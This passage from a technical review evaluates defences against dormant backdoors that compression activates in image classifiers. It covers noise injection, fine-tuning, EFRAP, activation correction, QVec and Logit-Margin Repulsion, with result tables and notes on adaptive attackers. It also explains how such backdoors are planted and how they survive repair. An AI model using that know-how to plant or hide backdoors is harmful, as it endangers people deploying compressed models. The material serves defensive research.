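| Tiny ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | Two-step | 98.0% | 12.0% | 6.5% | 0.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | Joint | 97.5% | 89.4% | 54.7% | 99.4% |

The weakest noise greatly reduced attack success for all five two-step backdoors but hardly affected the joint ones. For the two-step ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, attack success also rose again, as Ma's group described, from 6.8% to 43.1% while clean accuracy was still 89%. The very high figures in the last column mean little, because they come from two Tiny ImageNet models that classified fewer than 4% of clean images correctly.

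Hong's joint training may resist noise better because its objective covers several bit-widths. A weight just above a midpoint at 8 bits is usually not near one at 7 or 6 bits, so the backdoor cannot depend on a single set of weights that lie close to midpoints. Tian and colleagues' attack trains jointly for only one format, so testing it with noise would help separate the effect of joint training from that of covering several formats.

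The effect of the noise also depends on the bit width. At 4 bits, the weakest noise left the two-step attacks with success rates of 85% to 98%. Each quantization step is roughly 18 times as wide as at 8 bits, so the same noise pushes far fewer weights across a rounding midpoint.

Ma and colleagues recommend adding noise because it requires no images, labels or special quantizer, and because a standard deviation of 0.001 reduced the accuracy of the two-step 8-bit models by less than two points. The right amount is hard to choose because clean accuracy barely changes between the level that removes the backdoor and the level that restores it, and a deployer has no images with the trigger to tell the two apart. The experiments also did not test noise against an attacker who expected it.

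### Fine-tuning before and after compression

Before quantizing their backdoored ResNet18, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned it, meaning they trained all its layers a little further on a small part of the training data, using clean, correctly labelled images. After quantization, attack success averaged 11.0% at 8 bits and 10.3% at 4 bits, about what a model that ignored the trigger would score on their measure. They suggest that the attack leaves a model in an unstable position and that fine-tuning returns it to a stable one.

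Li and colleagues repeated this kind of test on ResNet-18 with three attacks, giving the defender labelled clean images equal to 5% of the data. The table shows attack success after fine-tuning and quantization; without fine-tuning, attack success was at least 96% in every case. "Joint, one format" is Tian and colleagues' attack, "joint, several formats" is Hong's, and "two-step" is Ma's.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8 bits | CIFAR-10, 4 bits | Tiny ImageNet, 8 bits | Tiny ImageNet, 4 bits |
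|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, one format | 1.7% | 8.3% | 6.0% | 94.4% |
| Joint, several formats | 3.1% | 4.0% | 8.9% | 5.1% |
| Two-step | 99.0% | 98.6% | 97.1% | 95.5% |

Fine-tuning removed Hong's backdoors and most of Tian's but did nothing to Ma's. Noise worked best on two-step attacks and poorly on Hong's. Fine-tuning may have failed on Ma's backdoors because the model already classifies clean images well, so fine-tuning moves most weights too little to change how they round. The quantized model in a two-step attack has a strong, ordinary backdoor, which would survive such small changes. None of these experiments combined noise with fine-tuning.

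More elaborate repair methods also worked poorly against the two-step attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8 bits, NAD, which trains the suspect model to match the internal signals of a fine-tuned copy, cut attack success to 6.6% but also cut clean accuracy from 85.2% to 39.7%. The next best method, I-BAU, kept accuracy at 83.5% but left attack success at 37.3%.

Guo and colleagues report that Silent Until Sparse, their attack on 2:4 sparsity, survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned with the original training settings on clean images amounting to 10% of the training data. Both forms of the attack still succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on all ten networks.

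This does not contradict Hong's result, because Guo's group fine-tuned the models after pruning, when the backdoor was already active. Clean images do not contain the trigger, so fine-tuning on them does little to remove an active backdoor. Fine-tuning before pruning could change which weights the pruning tool keeps, or disturb the balance between the backdoor and the weights that suppress it, but Guo's group did not test this. They did test another repair before pruning, called Channel Lipschitzness-based pruning, which needs no images and removes channels that respond unusually strongly to changes in their input. After this treatment and 2:4 pruning, attack success was still at least 96.9%.

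Fine-tuning requires more resources than adding noise, because the deployer needs labelled images and enough computing power to train the model. Hong's group argue that a user with those resources could instead train a low-precision model from scratch. That is true of someone with the full training set, but a few hundred or a few thousand labelled images are much easier to collect. In Li's tests, fine-tuning did not noticeably reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it reduced accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by 4 to 6 points at 8 bits.

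### Choosing which weights to round the other way

EFRAP (Error-guided Flipped Rounding with Activation Preservation), a 2024 method by Li and colleagues, acts during quantization. These attacks rely on the deployer rounding every weight to the nearest value, so EFRAP rounds some weights the other way.

Reversing the rounding of the weights with the largest errors, as in Li's first experiment, can ruin accuracy at 4 bits, because some of those weights also matter for clean images. EFRAP therefore searches for a set of reversals that disrupts the backdoor but preserves the layer's response to clean images.

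For each weight, the method sets up a number C between 0 and 1, where 0 means rounding down and 1 means rounding up. It then minimizes

Σ E·D(C, 1 − R) + λ_A (Wx − Ŵx)² + λ_P Σ [1 − 4(C − ½)²]

R is the choice nearest rounding would make, and 1 − R is the opposite choice. D is the cross-entropy between C and 1 − R, and E is the size of the error under nearest rounding. The first term therefore pushes every weight to round away from its nearest value, and pushes hardest where the error is large. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.051 has an error of 0.049, so the term pushes it strongly to round down. A weight of 0.098 has an error of only 0.002, so the push is very weak.

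The second term protects clean accuracy. As in the QuRA attack, it measures how far rounding moves the layer's output for clean images, from Wx to Ŵx. Its justification comes from a standard approximation. If rounding changes the weights by Δw, the training loss changes by about

g·Δw + ½ Δwᵀ H Δw

where g is the gradient and H describes how the loss curves around the current weights. After training, g is close to zero, so only the second part matters. Estimating H for one layer at a time reduces that part to the squared change in the layer's output. This is the same reasoning that Nagel and colleagues used for ordinary quantization, and it needs no labels.

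The last term, which QuRA also uses, pushes every C towards 0 or 1. EFRAP works through the network one layer at a time, then rounds up every weight whose C is above ½. It needs unlabelled clean images equal in number to 1% of the data. EFRAP took about seven minutes to quantize a ResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet on one consumer GPU.

The table gives results for ResNet-18, averaged over at least three runs. "Before" means ordinary nearest rounding.

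| Data | Bits | Attack | Attack success, before → EFRAP | Clean accuracy, before → EFRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Joint, one format | 99.9% → 1.1% | 88.6% → 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Joint, several formats | 99.2% → 1.0% | 91.7% → 93.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Two-step | 99.1% → 2.4% | 85.2% → 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | Joint, one format | 99.5% → 2.8% | 90.3% → 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | Joint, several formats | 100% → 2.1% | 88.6% → 92.7% |
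| CIFAR-10 | 4 | Two-step | 96.7% → 2.3% | 81.3% → 85.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | Joint, one format | 99.8% → 0.5% | 56.3% → 57.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | Joint, several formats | 99.3% → 4.3% | 54.6% → 55.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | Two-step | 96.8% → 0.9% | 55.9% → 58.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4 | Joint, one format | 98.3% → 2.4% | 50.4% → 55.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4 | Joint, several formats | 98.7% → 1.7% | 44.2% → 54.8% |
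| Tiny ImageNet | 4 | Two-step | 96.4% → 0.6% | 47.0% → 57.5% |

EFRAP also reduced attack success to below 1.5% on AlexNet, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 in tests of Hong's attack at 4 bits on CIFAR-10.

Accuracy rose in every row. Li's group suggest that removing the backdoor frees some of the quantized model's limited capacity. A simpler explanation is that much of the gain may come from the choice of rounding directions. Nagel and colleagues had already shown that choosing them to preserve a layer's output improves accuracy in models without backdoors. The largest gains were at 4 bits, where nearest rounding reduces accuracy most.

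In a CIFAR-10 test against the two-step attack at 4 bits, the first term alone cut attack success to 5.7% but reduced accuracy to 51.5%. Adding the second term raised accuracy to 84.4% and cut attack success to 1.7%. The comparison does not include the second term alone, so it is unclear how much of the protection would come from accuracy-preserving rounding without any deliberate reversals.

Li's group also retested the three outlier-handling quantizers for which Hong's paper gives some conflicting figures. Hong's attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at 8 bits succeeded 94.0% of the time with OMSE, 99.1% with OCS and 97.9% with ACIQ. These results support Hong's higher figures, and therefore the view that these quantizers are poor defences. The quantizers did better in some other settings, but not consistently.

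EFRAP requires control of the quantizer, because a standard converter uses its own rounding rule. A deployer might get around this by setting each full-precision weight to EFRAP's rounded value before conversion. The converter should then leave the weights unchanged, as long as it calculates the same scale.

The paper includes one test against an attacker who knew of the defence and trained the backdoor to work even when every weight rounds the other way. The attack succeeded 98.6% of the time under complete reversal, but 1.7% of the time under EFRAP. EFRAP reverses the rounding of only some weights, so the attacker had trained against a different change. An attacker who trained against EFRAP's actual choices would be a harder test.

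### Correcting the activations

A second method from the same group, by Li et al., corrects the quantized model layer by layer to realign its activations with those of the full-precision model, in which the backdoor is dormant. Quantization shifts activations more when the trigger is present.

The deployer has no images with the trigger, so cannot measure the larger shift directly. The method instead approximates the activations of such images from the full-precision model's batch-normalization statistics, which are running averages of the mean and spread of each channel's signals, recorded during training. These statistics are presumably informative because the attacker's training images included some with the trigger. A standard vision transformer has no batch normalization, so this part of the method would not apply to it directly.

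*Quantization as a Malicious Task* compares activation correction with EFRAP and with its own method, task arithmetic. The table shows the success rate of Hong's attack at 8 bits, where the methods differed most clearly.

| Data | Network | EFRAP | Activation correction | Task arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 23.9% | 9.2% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG13 | 47.5% | 9.7% | 0.3% |
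| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 6.8% | 7.3% | 1.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 1.8% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Activation correction performed about as well as EFRAP or better in these tests. In all five cases, it gave higher clean accuracy than using no defence. Like EFRAP, it changes the quantization process, so the deployer needs control of the quantizer.

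The 23.9% for EFRAP on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 conflicts with the 1.0% that EFRAP's developers measured for the same attack, data and architecture. The discrepancy could come from differences in how the two groups trained the attacked model or ran the defence. Both groups had an interest in the outcome, so an independent comparison would be more reliable.

### Subtracting the change that quantization makes

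Task arithmetic comes from research on combining fine-tuned models. When a model is trained for a new task, the difference between its new and old weights is a direction in weight space. Adding that difference to another copy of the model can give it some of the new ability, and subtracting it can remove the ability.

*Quantization as a Malicious Task* applies this to dormant backdoors, in a method called QVec. QVec calculates the change from the full-precision weights W to the quantized ones Q(W), δ = Q(W) − W, and moves the full-precision weights some distance in the opposite direction:

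W′ = W − αδ

The deployer then quantizes W′ in the normal way. The number α sets the size of the correction.

Suppose the scale is 0.1 and α is 0.3. A weight of 0.051 rounds to 0.1, so δ is 0.049 and the corrected weight is 0.051 − 0.3 × 0.049 = 0.036, which rounds to 0. A weight of 0.08 also rounds to 0.1, but its δ is only 0.02, so the corrected weight is 0.074, which still rounds to 0.1.

If the scale s stays the same, a weight rounds differently after the correction only when its original error was larger than s/(2(1 + α)). For α = 0.3, this threshold is about 0.38 of a step, and about 23% of weights exceed it if errors are spread evenly. QVec therefore does much the same as Li's first experiment, reversing the rounding of the weights with the largest errors. It is simpler than EFRAP because it edits the model before quantization without changing the quantizer, but it does not choose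 which roundings to reverse so as to protect accuracy on clean images.

To limit the damage, QVec tries several values of α and keeps only those that preserve at least a set share of accuracy in both the full-precision and quantized models. The 20 tests covered five combinations of network and dataset, two attacks and two bit-widths. With the minimum set at 95%, attack success was below 2% in 14 tests and between 5% and 13% in the other six, five of them at 4 bits. At 8 bits, the change in clean accuracy ranged from a gain of 2.6 points to a loss of 3.6 points. Raising the minimum to 98% generally preserved more accuracy, but in one case no correction met it, so the model went unprotected.

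These results may be better than a deployer could achieve. The published algorithm chooses the α with the lowest attack success among those that preserve enough accuracy. Measuring attack success requires images with the trigger, which the defender does not have in the paper's scenario. Choosing the largest permitted α instead might not work as well, because the backdoor was weakest at an intermediate value in the paper's language-model test. Apart from the images with the trigger, the method needs only one extra quantization and some labelled images to measure accuracy, with no retraining.

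The paper also tests an attacker who knows about QVec and plants a few extreme weights and activations to distort the quantization scale. On CIFAR-10 at 8 bits, this lowered the attacked ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 90.2% to 61.2%, so few people would have deployed it. QVec still cut attack success from 91.9% to 8.0% at 8 bits, and from 50.1% to 20.3% at 4 bits. The experiment does not rule out that an attacker who trained directly against the corrected model could do better.

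QVec assumes an honest quantizer that rounds to nearest. It does not remove ordinary backdoors, because they do not depend on the change quantization makes.

### Widening the margin

The methods designed for quantization cannot be expected to stop a backdoor that pruning activates. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, which Yang, Xu and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026, describes a more general method. It retrains the full-precision model so that the suspected target class scores well below the winning class on clean images. The trigger and the compression together then have to raise the target class's score much further to change a prediction.

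The method first guesses the target class. It trains a copy of the model to misclassify a small batch of clean images until accuracy is close to random guessing. The copy loses ordinary knowledge faster than it loses the backdoor, so the method picks the class to which the copy still gives the highest average log-probability. This guess was correct in all of the paper's localization tests. But the method always picks a class, so the deployer cannot use the result to determine whether the model has a backdoor.

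The main training phase uses three losses. The first is normal cross-entropy, but only for images that do not belong to the suspected class. The second applies to the same images and is

max(0, z_c − z_max + 3)

where z_c is the score of the suspected class c and z_max is the highest score among the other classes. Suppose the suspected class is "airplane" and a picture of a cat scores 9 for "cat" and 7 for "airplane". The loss is 7 − 9 + 3 = 1, and it reaches zero only when "airplane" is at least 3 points behind. The third loss penalizes any picture whose correct class leads its nearest rival by less than 0.5, which keeps the boundaries between the other classes stable.

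This phase makes the model worse at recognising real airplanes. The method then finds the input channels whose last-layer weights for the suspected class changed most. It removes those channels because they are the most likely route from the trigger to the target class, then fine-tunes the model on clean images of every class to repair the lost accuracy.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and clean, labelled images equal in number to 1% of the test set. They created the dormant backdoors with Tian and colleagues' attacks, using 8-bit quantization or 50% pruning for compression. All columns except the last show attack success.

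| Attack | No defence | EFRAP | Activation correction | Logit-Margin Repulsion | Clean accuracy, no defence → Logit-Margin Repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, simpler version | 99.7% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 91.6% → 91.2% |
| Quantization, imitating a clean model | 99.6% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 93.7% → 91.9% |
| Pruning | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 1.5% | 81.7% → 84.1% |
| Nine ordinary backdoors (average) | 96.8% | 89.4% | 81.4% | 0.5% | 95.6% → 95.0% |

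EFRAP and activation correction failed on the pruning attack, as expected of methods that repair the effects of rounding. Logit-Margin Repulsion also covers ordinary backdoors, which is an advantage because a deployer does not know which kind of backdoor a model might have. On VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, it reduced the success rate of the quantization attacks to below 1% and lowered accuracy by at most one point.

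An older general method called MNP, which removes neurons according to the size of their weights, came fairly close. It left attack success at 0.7% and 1.0% for the two quantization attacks and 4.7% for the pruning attack. But it reduced accuracy much more on the quantized models, by between 5 and 6 points.

A test on an ordinary backdoor supports the idea behind the method. The test used only the first two losses, with too little data and too low a learning rate for normal fine-tuning to work. Attack success fell as the required margin increased, from 69.6% with a margin of 1 to 42.8% with 2, 36.0% with 5 and 4.8% with 10.

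The evidence on dormant backdoors is narrower than the table may suggest, because all three attacks come from one research group and use joint training. Ma's two-step attack, which survived ordinary fine-tuning, and Silent Until Sparse would be harder tests of any method that retrains the full-precision model. The pruning attack tested here was also a poor one, since pruning lowered the model's accuracy from 90.9% to 81.7%, enough for a deployer to notice. The experiments do not include an attacker who knew of the defence. Such an attacker could try to make the first step pick the wrong class, so that the method widens the wrong margin.
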